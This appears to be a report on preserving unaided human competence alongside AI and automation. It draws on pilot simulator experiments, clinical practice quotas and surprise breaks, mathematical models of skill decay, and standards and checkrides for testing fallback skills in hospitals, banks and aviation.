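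All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost more than half its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the ten with predictable practice did, and four of that group lost control in the air. The groups were small and the researchers moved a few pilots between them to balance them, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

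The varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding more than their handling. In a separate landing test, the two groups made similar control movements before and after the training. The benefit was also specific to the failures they had practised. The groups did about equally well when given a false airspeed reading, which the training had not covered.

A mandate that counts simulator hours would give both groups the same credit. An instructor might have preferred the predictable training, because pilots in the varied sessions took longer to identify what had failed.

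The researchers tested the pilots soon after the practice and in the same simulator, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a real aircraft. The Air France 447 crew had practiced handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the exercise did not prepare them for the real failure.

Medicine has less simulator training than aviation. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, point out that the European Union requires airline pilots to do 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Eye surgeons have drills for a serious surgical complication, but hospitals run them ad hoc. Ong and colleagues want simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians learn when to trust or override it.

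### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital could also require doctors to record their own opinion before the software shows its answer. This is probably the easiest kind of practice to introduce, because the patient still benefits from the AI. It would also help the trainee in Nguyen's example, who otherwise only edits the AI's list of possible diagnoses.

The evidence that independent effort preserves skill is indirect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles while AI was available gained more ability. But they chose how hard to try, so those who tried harder might have improved more anyway. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites research in which interfaces that made people think more deliberately reduced their overreliance on AI but required extra effort. This research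 concerns how people use AI in the moment, not what they can do without it a year later.

People can also get round the requirement by entering a quick guess. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that experts who judge AI output should write a detailed rationale, or a "pre-mortem" listing ways the decision could go wrong. Asking for the rationale before the AI's answer appears would make it harder to get by with a quick guess, but it would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

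This kind of practice suits tasks that end in a single answer, such as reading a scan. It doesn't suit colonoscopy with software that marks growths as the camera moves, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice. A pilot also can't fly an approach by hand and then see how the autopilot would have flown it. For continuous tasks like these, people have to do some of the work with the automation off.

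### Real cases without AI

Ong and colleagues want hospitals to consider "minimum unaided practice" for qualified clinicians and to set "manual proficiency quotas", which would have doctors handle some cases without AI. They cite the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres as an early warning. They also suggest restricting younger doctors' access to AI until those doctors have basic clinical competence.

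They do not say how large the quota should be. They also present quotas as a lesson from aviation, although the FAA advises airlines against quotas that lack scientific evidence.

The cases without AI would also serve as a baseline for spotting a decline in either the doctors or the software. This is a good idea, but the results would be easy to misread. Heydari points out that taking the AI away shows what people can do now, not what they could have done if they had never used it. To estimate that, a hospital needs a comparison group with a different history of practice.

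Heydari also gives an example of how comparing scores with and without AI can mislead. Suppose doctors score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and a few years later they score 85 and 70. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, so the AI looks more valuable, even though the doctors now do worse both with and without it. A hospital therefore needs to track the unaided score, preferably starting before it introduces the AI.

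Someone also has to choose which cases people do alone. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed set of working procedures for teams that use AI, leaves this choice to the team. If the AI normally produces a type of work and people only review it, the team must periodically schedule some of that work for people to do alone and label it "AI-restricted". In Bara's invented example, a software developer admits to not having written a unit test (a small automatic check on a piece of code) from scratch in three months, so the team schedules a round of testing without AI.

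Bara sets no minimum frequency and has not tested the system on real teams. He concedes that teams under pressure may drop periodic human-only work first. He also counts weekly checking of AI output as preserving skill, which is doubtful because the research on pilots gives little reason to think monitoring counts as practice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes letting software choose the tasks. The system would track what each junior staff member can do and assign work slightly beyond it. The AI would help at first, for example by supplying a template, and withdraw that help as the person improved. This is more promising than having juniors watch an AI work, but neither approach has been tested.

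A simulation by Heydari gives some theoretical support for adjusting assignments to people's progress. It modeled a workflow in which human review improved both people and AI, but there was too little human time to review everything. Assigning reviewers according to how skills were developing produced better results than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the benefit. However, the simulation aimed to maximize a team's output, not to prepare people to work without AI.

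Managers who want to avoid harm will tend to choose easy cases for practice, just as pilots fly by hand when the workload is low and the weather is good. This is sensible at the time, but people may have to take over when the work is hard. Practice on real cases can keep them fluent in the ordinary task, but they need simulation to practice the hard cases.

### Surprise breaks

Where AI use has become routine, Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from it, to see whether clinicians are ready to work safely without it. They cite *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), but that paper proposes a different test. In its "reliance drill", an organisation secretly plants mistakes in the AI's advice, and people pass if they reject them.

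In one of their examples, a chatbot instructed to mislead attributes a heart sound to the wrong disorder. A doctor who spots the error has practised checking an AI that is still available. This helps against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, but spotting a bad answer can be easier than producing a good one. In a surprise break there is no answer to check, so the doctor has to practise reversion.

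Hunter and colleagues warn that either exercise, if run unannounced during normal work to make it realistic, could coincide with an emergency. They suggest letting a manager secretly choose a safe time or giving some doctors the power to suspend drills. They consider drills on live nuclear command and control systems too dangerous at any time.

Staff may also become anxious or learn to distrust the AI too much. Some may turn to an unmonitored AI tool on the internet, which would defeat the purpose of a surprise break. This is a realistic worry because many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI after being told not to.

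Surprise breaks are probably better as a test than as practice, because no hospital could impose them often enough to maintain a skill. They might still teach people to stay prepared. Liu and colleagues withdrew AI without warning only once per person, so their results do not show whether people cope better after several breaks.

### Whether anything has to depend on the decision

People can clearly learn when nothing is at stake. Half an hour of well-designed practice made a large difference for the pilots in the Dutch simulator, who risked only embarrassment. It is less clear whether practice without consequences can maintain a skill for years, because none of these studies compares the same practice with and without consequences.

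Real consequences probably help mainly by making people try. If a hospital asked its radiologists to read 20 old scans a month and nobody looked at the answers, some would soon click through the scans without reading them carefully. Checking the answers would solve much of this problem without putting any patient at risk.

Old cases also have an advantage over live ones, because their outcomes are already known. A doctor who misses a growth during a colonoscopy may not find out for years, if ever, and so learns nothing from the mistake. A doctor practising on archived scans with confirmed diagnoses can see a mistake within seconds. Past cases with feedback may well be better practice for recognising disease than live cases without it.

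It is harder to practise acting on one's own judgment. A radiologist might read archived scans very well and still be unwilling to overrule the software when a mistake could harm a real patient. Competence mandates are partly meant to produce people who will refuse to approve a bad decision, so it seems reasonable to do most practice on cases with known answers but keep some real cases in which the person makes the final decision. This is a judgment about what practice is for, and no experiment has tested it.

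### A model of the minimum practice share

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate how much practice is enough. They describe the change in human skill over time with the equation

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI.

The first term is learning. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. Their learning rate is proportional to the skill they already have, apart from a small allowance, ε, for starting again from almost nothing, and it falls as they approach full competence. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

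In the full model, people choose how much to delegate. A mandate could instead fix the share of tasks that people do themselves (the practice share, m), so that D = 1 − m. Setting ε to zero to keep the algebra simple gives

dH/dt = H[αm(1 − H) − β(1 − m)]

Skill stops changing when the expression in square brackets equals zero, which happens at

H = 1 − (β/α)(1 − m)/m

This is above zero only if αm is greater than β(1 − m), which means the practice share m must be greater than β/(α + β). Below that minimum, people forget faster than they learn at every level of skill, so their skill eventually falls to zero.

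Suppose, for illustration, that β/α is 0.2. The minimum practice share is then 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. Long-run skill is 0.20 with a practice share of 20%, 0.53 with 30%, and 0.80 with 50%. If the model is right, a regulator who sets a quota slightly too low could lose most of the skill the quota was meant to protect. Restoring ε to the paper's value of 0.01 hardly changes this. With a practice share of 10%, skill settles at about 0.01 instead of zero.

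The minimum depends only on β/α, and the paper does not establish that ratio for any profession. For medicine and aviation, Park and colleagues set α to 1 and estimated only β, using a simplified equation that omits learning. Their simulations use an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.03, which would make the minimum 37.5%. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. That fit implies a minimum of about 24%, but scores can fall for many reasons, and the researchers accept that they have not shown the internet is the cause.

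### What the simulated mandates achieve

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with access to an AI rated 0.9 on the same scale as human skill. The people started at about 0.8. Without a mandate, their skill fell to 0.159. These are the results with one:

| Tasks that people must do without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

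The paper's abstract highlights that a 20% mandate preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. The arithmetic is correct, but capability in the baseline collapses almost completely. Under the 20% mandate, people still lose more than 60% of their initial skill, although the introduction describes it as preserving "the majority of human capability". They end up well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, and only the 40% mandate gets them above it.

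A 20% mandate in these simulations may also have people practicing on much more than 20% of tasks. Park and colleagues assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. If people do the other 30%, plus a fifth of the tasks that AI could do, they practice on 44% of all tasks. With the simulations' values of α and β, practicing on only 20% of all tasks would be below the minimum, and skill would eventually fall almost to zero.

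The paper also reports that simulated people become more skilled when the AI fails often. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, their final skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346. They gain skill from doing the task, just as they would on a scheduled day without AI. The surprise itself adds nothing, so the result doesn't favor surprise breaks over scheduled ones.

The link to real pilots is weak. Park and colleagues treat a finding that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator as a 38% loss of skill over 240 months of using the autopilot, which gives a β of 0.002 per month. But nobody had given those pilots the same test 20 years earlier. Park and colleagues reason that nearly all of them would have passed because they had once mastered the tasks, but a pilot can master a task in training and still make mistakes on a difficult test.

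Even with a baseline, the share of people who fail a test doesn't measure how much skill people have lost on average. A small decline could make 38% of pilots fail if most had been only just good enough to pass, but the same failure rate would mean a much larger decline if most had been far above the pass mark.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their central prediction, that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, is a hypothesis. They think existing evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the collapse. However, given how they estimated the rate for pilots, the evidence for the forgetting rates is weaker than they think.

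### A similar model with no minimum

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a similar model and reached a different answer. When the practice share is fixed, any amount of practice above zero preserves some skill. In the notation used above, skill settles at m/(m + Δ(1 − m)), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. Setting Δ to 0.2 as well allows a rough comparison:

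| Practice share | Long-run skill, Park and colleagues | Long-run skill, Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The models nearly agree at 50% but differ greatly at the low shares that an employer would prefer, because they make different assumptions about people with little skill left. In Park's model, learning and forgetting both shrink in proportion to skill, so if forgetting outpaces learning, it keeps doing so as skill falls. In Huang and Vishnoi's, forgetting shrinks faster than learning, so even a little practice eventually stops the decline.

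Huang and Vishnoi's assumption seems more realistic for an individual. Beginners learn from practice despite having almost no skill, and relearning is usually even faster. The minimum practice share may therefore result from Park's equation rather than from how people learn. But Huang and Vishnoi intend their model to show general patterns, not to serve as a calibrated account of behavior. Its results also depend heavily on the assumed speed of forgetting. If Δ is 2, the value they use in their illustrations, a practice share of 20% preserves a skill of only 0.11.

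In each of the models, people who are free to delegate more as the AI outperforms them can end up with either high or very low skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a small difference in initial skill or reliance can determine which outcome occurs, and a better AI makes the low one more likely. Performance can improve at first and still end up worse than it would have been without AI.

With a fixed practice share, people practice the same amount however good the AI becomes, so neither formula depends on its quality. This is a reason to prefer a binding minimum to advice, because workers who decide for themselves how much to practice will see the AI doing better and hand over more to it. The argument depends on assumptions about how people behave, but not on any particular rate of forgetting.

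### The closest experiment

Volz, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, came closest to directly varying the share of practice done manually. They randomly divided people into three groups and had them do flight-planning calculations five times, once every two weeks. One group always worked manually. Another alternated between manual and automated work. The third worked manually in the first and last trials and used automation in the three between.

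The group that relied on automation lost the most skill and had the highest workload. The manual group lost the least and the alternating group was in between, so more practice preserved more skill. Volz (2018), in the master's thesis *Cognitive skill degradation*, adds that people's calculation and estimation skills had deteriorated after nine weeks, and that using the automated aid was not enough to maintain them. A later journal article, *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, also reports the largest decline in the automation group and the smallest in the manual group.

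These groups represent only three levels of practice. Between the first and last trials, one group did all three tasks manually, the alternating group did one and the third group did none. A regulator cannot tell from these results whether doing one task in ten manually would have been enough, or whether the alternating group would have held steady or kept declining over several years. The task was also a set of calculations every two weeks, which is far from the daily work of a doctor or an airline pilot.

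Studies of working professionals have the opposite weakness. *Flying the Needles*, for example, used a realistic task but did not set how much each pilot practiced.

No experiment has established a practice share that keeps any professional skill at an acceptable level, so a figure such as 20% is a guess. Such an experiment would randomly assign professionals to different shares, test them without AI beforehand, and retest them over a year or more. Park and colleagues call for randomised trials along these lines. A hospital group that adopted Ong's quotas could run one at little extra cost by setting different quotas in different departments.

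## Defining unaided competence, including for tasks that never existed without AI

A quota of work done without AI needs to specify which tools people have to give up. Pilots would call it manual flying if they had only the basic instruments, but also if they still had the flight director and autothrottle, as Casner's 747 pilots did at the middle level of automation. A rule that required "manual flying" without naming the tools would let an airline choose the easier kind.

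Medicine has a similar problem. The radiologists' model law calls for physicians who can interpret images without the AI, but some scanners now use AI to construct the image. If every AI system were off, there might be no usable image to interpret.

A regulator can define unaided work by listing either the tools that must be off or the tools that may stay on. Listing the permitted tools, such as "the basic flight instruments", seems safer because a list of forbidden tools goes out of date whenever a supplier releases a new one. The permitted tools should be those that would still work during the failures the rule is meant to cover. Tools that share a power supply, a network or a sensor tend to fail together, as the autopilot and autothrust did on Air France 447 when the airspeed readings went wrong.

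The rule also needs a fixed level of performance, because a comparison with assisted work would be misleading. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people may do worse without a tool because the tool is missing, not because using it made them less able. A rule that required staff to score no more than 10% below their assisted performance would get harder to meet every time the AI improved, even if their own skill stayed the same.

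### Tasks nobody ever did by hand

For flying and reading scans, a regulator can start from what competent people did before the automation arrived. Some tasks have no such history.

Designers make some fighter aircraft unstable so that they are more agile. Flight computers keep these aircraft steady with many small corrections a second. No pilot could learn to react that fast, so the designers rely on spare computers. A competence mandate could still cover other parts of the job, such as navigating, or landing after some of the computers have failed.

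Screening is different because each piece of the work is easy. A moderator can judge one social media post, and a bank clerk can judge one payment. But no staff has ever been able to read all the posts on a large platform.

Large software systems written by AI are harder to classify. A programmer can read any one function and could probably have written it. But if AI agents wrote a million lines in a few weeks, nobody has had the whole design in mind, and there is no human author to ask. It isn't obvious what understanding such a system would involve. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, describes a 1980s doctoral thesis on this question, which drew on transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. He hopes some of its lessons will carry over to mathematics, since a proof in a checking language such as Lean is a kind of program.

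The AI proofs of 2026 provide a detailed record of what people can do with difficult work that no human wrote.

### Producing a result and checking it

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of a set of switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its three switches is in the named position, and the goal is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n switches, for some fixed positive number c.

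In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the details. Ignoring a smaller factor, the new algorithm runs in time 2 raised to a constant times n log log n/√(log n), which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any constant c > 0. Humans had not produced such an algorithm in 27 years.

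Lean verified the steps of the proof, but someone still had to confirm that the statement it verified was the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that it was, for a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that even the best version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number the original paper does not give. The algorithm would therefore not speed up any real computation. Szeider didn't need to be able to find the proof himself to check the statement or calculate this number.

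Understanding a proof takes more than checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. The outside experts who studied OpenAI's refutation had a harder text. 许 (2026) writes in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, that Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable" and that the team wrote a clearer one before the release. They also planned a working group to produce a fully human-readable proof, with an online review before the end of the year and a meeting in 2027.

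By the time Fortnow wrote, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages. In their statement on AI, quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they credit themselves with the main ideas but report using ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions. So at least one of these proofs was not unaided. All of them were also much easier to find than the original, because the researchers already knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working method.

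Researchers have also begun to build on the refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis, which remains plausible, still supports the usual way of proving that other problems are hard. Aaronson expects this kind of benefit from human understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he thinks mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in OpenAI's earlier batch of papers could use them for all sorts of new things.

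Mathematicians could not meet a competence mandate that required them to produce results like this one unaided, but they evidently can check, simplify and extend such a result. This was a favourable case, though, because a famous theorem attracted some of the best people in the field, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis. Mathematicians had more trouble with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They were still working through it in late September, according to *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026). Most AI-written software will get far less expert attention than either proof.

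Checking an answer isn't always easy, either. In the logic problem 3-SAT, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed setting of the variables works, but nobody knows a quick way to check a claim that no setting works. Similarly, in payment screening, an analyst can examine a payment that the AI blocked, but confirming that the AI missed nothing would mean examining every payment it let through.

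### Five possible standards

A rule could require people to do any of five things with the listed tools off or, for error detection, without relying on the AI's judgment.

| Standard | What people must be able to do | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the output | Do the task as well and as fast as the AI | Full service | Tasks where the AI exceeds human speed, scale or ability |
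| Reduced service | Do an agreed part of the task | The most important functions or users | Tasks that people cannot divide up; long outages |
| Safe state | Bring the system to a condition where it does no harm | Life and property in the first minutes | Systems that cannot safely stop |
| Detect and diagnose | Notice wrong outputs and find the cause | Quality while the AI is running | Outages; reviewers who share the AI's errors |
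| Rebuild | Restore the capability within a set time | Independence from one system or supplier | The time before the replacement is ready |

Requiring people to match the AI's output can protect the wrong skills, even though it sounds like the strictest standard, because a person who reproduces the AI's mistakes would meet it. Where people did the task before AI, a regulator would do better to require a fixed level of skill, such as that of a competent practitioner at that time.

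The safe-state standard suits a reactor that needs no outside support, but not a hospital. A reduced-service standard fits the hospital better, since doctors can read the urgent scans first. Reduced service doesn't work for a fighter aircraft that has to be stabilised continuously.

Companies will probably like the standard of detecting and diagnosing errors, because it lets them automate everything and keep a few reviewers. But it is harder to meet than it looks. Most of Casner's pilots kept following the faulty altimeter even after noticing that something was wrong. Reviewers may also learn the AI's mistakes. In a medical-training study by Vicente and colleagues, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, trainees who had received AI advice reproduced its systematic bias when they later worked alone. They scored slightly higher than the other trainees on cases where the AI had been right.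 A test made up of those cases would have made them look more competent, so a test for this standard needs plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong.

Rebuilding is much easier if someone still has the knowledge, as with the US Navy and celestial navigation. A rule for AI would also have to specify whether people may use a different AI to rebuild, as Mazor and Pass did in mathematics. Allowing this seems fine if the danger is that one supplier withdraws its product, but it would defeat the purpose if the danger is an attack or a legal order that disables every comparable system.

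These standards mostly guard against AI failure. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once someone has set the goal. Yao argues that people would still need to be able to set goals, give reasons for decisions, challenge them, refuse or redesign the system, and take part in the practices through which they learn judgment. The rebuilding standard would keep its value even with a perfect AI, because refusing the system is of little use if people have no alternative to it. Detecting errors would lose most of its value, although someone would still have to notice if the AI was pursuing the wrong goal.

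### A bank's AI fraud screening

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day. An AI system scores each one before it goes through and blocks 10,000 of them, and 200 analysts review the blocked payments.

Requiring analysts to match the AI is not feasible. At one minute per payment, the bank would need nearly 21,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and its customers would have to wait at the till while someone read their details. A regulator who insisted on this standard would in effect limit how many payments the bank could handle.

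In a reduced service, the 200 analysts could check about 96,000 payments a day, or just under 1%. The bank would presumably check the largest transfers and let the small ones through. This would protect customers from losing their savings in one transfer, but fraudsters who discovered the threshold would start sending smaller amounts. The bank could add fixed limits, for example on payments to new recipients. A simple computer program would enforce those limits, so the rule would have to include it among the permitted tools.

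The safe state is hard to identify. Blocking every payment stops the fraud, but within hours people can't buy food and businesses can't pay their staff. Letting every payment through keeps the shops open but exposes customers to theft. Holding transfers to new recipients and allowing the rest might be a tolerable compromise for a day.

To detect errors, analysts could judge a sample of payments without seeing the AI's score. The sample has to include payments that the AI approved, or the analysts will never find the fraud it misses. But if one approved payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no fraud. The bank would learn more from customers' complaints, which analysts could trace to a cause. Diagnosis also matters to honest customers, because if the AI starts blocking payments from one neighbourhood, somebody at the bank has to be able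 to find out why and fix it.

A rebuilding standard might give the bank 90 days to replace the system using its own staff and records. The bank would need good data and engineers who understand fraud. The AI makes that data harder to collect because, when it blocks a payment, the bank often never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. After several years, the bank would have extensive records of the AI's decisions but limited evidence of which payments were fraudulent.

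The bank probably needs a combination. Reduced service would get it through the first days of an outage, and the ability to rebuild would protect it if the supplier went out of business. The bank also needs analysts who can diagnose errors, because neither of the other two would help while the AI was running and making unnoticed mistakes. A rule that required only "human fraud-detection capability" would let the bank pick whichever of these was cheapest.

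### The 737 MAX trim wheel

A standard can also seem adequate but require something that people cannot physically do. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic system meant to help prevent stalls. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The fallback was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

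The Ethiopian government's preliminary report found that the crew could not manually counter the nose-down setting before they lost control in a dive that reached 500 knots, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. The report did not establish whether the crew did not know how to use the trim wheel or could not turn it because the aircraft was flying too fast.

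There is good mechanical reason to suspect that the aircraft's speed made the wheel hard to turn. When the nose drops, pilots pull back on the controls, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser. As an engineer explains in The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*, the air pressing on the elevator then creates a force that opposes the screw mechanism the wheel has to turn. This force increases with the aircraft's speed. The wheel was therefore hardest to turn when the pilots most needed it, in a fast dive while they were pulling back.

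More practice would help pilots who did not know how to use the wheel, but if the load was too great, only a change to the aircraft or procedure would help. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2022) listed the crews' recognition of the problem and their response as a safety issue, along with MCAS's repeated commands and reliance on a single sensor.

If a competence mandate for the 737 MAX had required pilots to "trim the aircraft manually," every one of them could have passed on a calm flight at low speed. The standard needs to state the worst conditions in which the fallback has to work, and someone has to measure whether it does. For the 737 MAX, that means measuring the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed and comparing it with the strength of the weaker pilots on the roster. Software fallbacks can also fail when they are needed. A bank might train its analysts to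 work from a backup list of payments when a server fails, even though the list comes from that server.

### Who should choose the standard, and when to revise it

The organisation that runs the system knows most about the task, but it has an interest in choosing a standard that its staff already meet. The AI's supplier has a similar interest in keeping the list of failures short. Under the NRC's Part 53, the regulator sets the criteria and the company has to show that its design meets them, which is a reasonable division of labour. A regulator could similarly decide which payments the bank must continue during an outage and let the bank work out how.

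Choosing a standard partly means deciding whose losses matter more. Fraud analysts, for example, have no special authority to decide whether a bank should protect people's savings or keep the shops open. Yao argues more generally that a system's technical success cannot settle which goals it should serve. The regulator should therefore consult the people who would bear the losses before it picks a standard. Practitioners should have a say in whether the standard is achievable, since they will have to take over.

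A standard needs revision when the task changes, for example if the bank's payments double and the same 200 analysts can check only half as large a share of them. It also needs revision when the list of tools changes, or when an accident or drill shows that the fallback doesn't work. Suppliers update AI models too often for a full review every time, so a regulator could require one after any major change and otherwise every few years.

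Regulators will also face pressure to lower standards, and they should look closely at the reason. A redesign that makes the system fail safely can justify a lower standard, as it did for self-reliant reactors. If a company wants a lower standard only because its staff can no longer pass, they have lost the skill the mandate was written to preserve, and the remedy is more training or less automation.

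## Checkrides, examinations and drills as proof of competence

A regulator that sets a standard for unaided competence needs a way to test whether people meet it. Airlines have the most experience with this, because their pilots regularly take checkrides, practical tests in which an examiner watches a pilot fly an aircraft or simulator. Every working airline pilot has passed these tests, but in experiments many of them handled a well-practised emergency badly when it came as a surprise.

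### What a regulator needs from a test

A regulator can't watch people at work every day, so it has to infer from a short test what they would do if the automation failed. The inference is only reasonable if the test has:

- **The right person.** A hospital that sends its best radiologist to be tested has shown little about whoever works the night shift.
- **The stated tools off.** Otherwise candidates can leave much of the flying to the autopilot.
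- **Tasks not known in advance.** Otherwise people can rehearse the answer.
- **A fixed pass standard.** An examiner who can adjust the standard may lower it when staff are short.
- **An independent examiner.** Someone whose employer needs the candidate back at work has a reason to be generous.
- **A consequence for failure.** The usual one is to take the person off the task until they pass.

### The airline proficiency check

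The traditional American test is the proficiency check, which section 121.441 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires captains to pass every year. It usually takes place in a simulator and follows a set list of manoeuvres, including an engine failure on take-off and a missed approach. The pilot must fly at least one approach by hand with an engine out. If the pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give training on the spot and let the pilot repeat it. A pilot who still fails cannot fly for the airline until they pass.

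The check does well on consequences and on testing the right person. It does less well on independence, since the examiner is often an FAA-approved airline employee. Its biggest weakness is predictability. Landman (2018) notes that regulations require type-specific checks to use standardised scenarios, which pilots can largely anticipate. Standardisation is fairer to candidates, but it also means they can work out what to practise.

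### The Advanced Qualification Program

The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes an alternative to traditional training, available to US airlines since 1990, that replaces a required number of training hours with assessed proficiency. The airline breaks each job into tasks and subtasks, and writes an objective for each one that states what the pilot must do, in what conditions and within what tolerances. Before approving the programme, the FAA must judge it at least as good as traditional training.

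The airline trains or tests pilots every 12 months on tasks that they rarely perform in ordinary flying and that would be dangerous to do badly, and every 24 months on rare tasks that matter less. It only has to check a sample of the tasks that pilots perform routinely.

Automation can cause tasks to be misclassified under this scheme. Pilots make an approach on every flight, so an airline might class approaches as routine, even if the autopilot flies nearly all of them. That classification would be right for supervising an approach but not for flying one by hand. The FAA's sample task list has a separate entry for approaches flown by the autopilot, but each airline writes its own list.

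The main test is a simulated flight of perhaps six or eight linked events, which examines judgment and teamwork as well as handling. The overall result is a pass or a fail, but the FAA wants finer grades for the individual items. On its example scale of 1 to 5, a 2 means the pilot was safe, but any worse performance would have been unsatisfactory. An airline can therefore notice a pilot slipping from a 4 to a 3 before that pilot fails.

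The programme's most useful feature for a competence mandate is probably the "first look", in which examiners test pilots on chosen tasks before any briefing or practice in that session. This lets the airline measure how much skill has faded since the last session, and tests pilots without practice beforehand, as a real emergency would.

Critics worry about flexibility because it saves money. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, points out that an airline can shorten its training as long as pilots still meet the objectives. That is fine if the objectives cover what pilots will need in an emergency, but if they don't, the airline has cut training that might have filled the gap.

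### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. All 18 responded correctly when these emergencies came in the form they knew from training, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots responded more slowly and often struggled or made critical errors. Some never recognised what was happening.

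Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, criticises the use of a second pilot who worked for the researchers and acted only when asked. Real crews don't work this way, and the arrangement was particularly odd when that person was playing the captain. It might have made everyone perform worse, but the pilots handled the familiar emergencies perfectly under the same conditions.

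Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, ran a more controlled comparison. Twenty airline pilots reviewed the procedure for recovering from a stall and practised recoveries in a simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise, in varying order. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot it would come at a landmark. For the surprise, they pretended a new experiment about disorientation had begun, and triggered the stall while the pilot was looking down at a motion-sickness scale.

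| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough to stop the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when surprised, and none completed more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Some of that delay must come from looking away from the instruments, and Kinney argues that the experiment can't separate surprise from distraction. That limitation matters less to a regulator than to a psychologist, because real failures also happen while pilots are looking at something else.

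All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls, losing on average only about 190 feet more when surprised. The pass rate depends heavily on the standard. An examiner who required only a recovery would have passed everyone both times, while one who required pilots to lower the nose first would have passed 16 in the expected stall and 6 in the surprise stall. It isn't obvious which standard is right. The pilots saved the aircraft, but a sloppy recovery that works at a comfortable height could fail nearer the ground.

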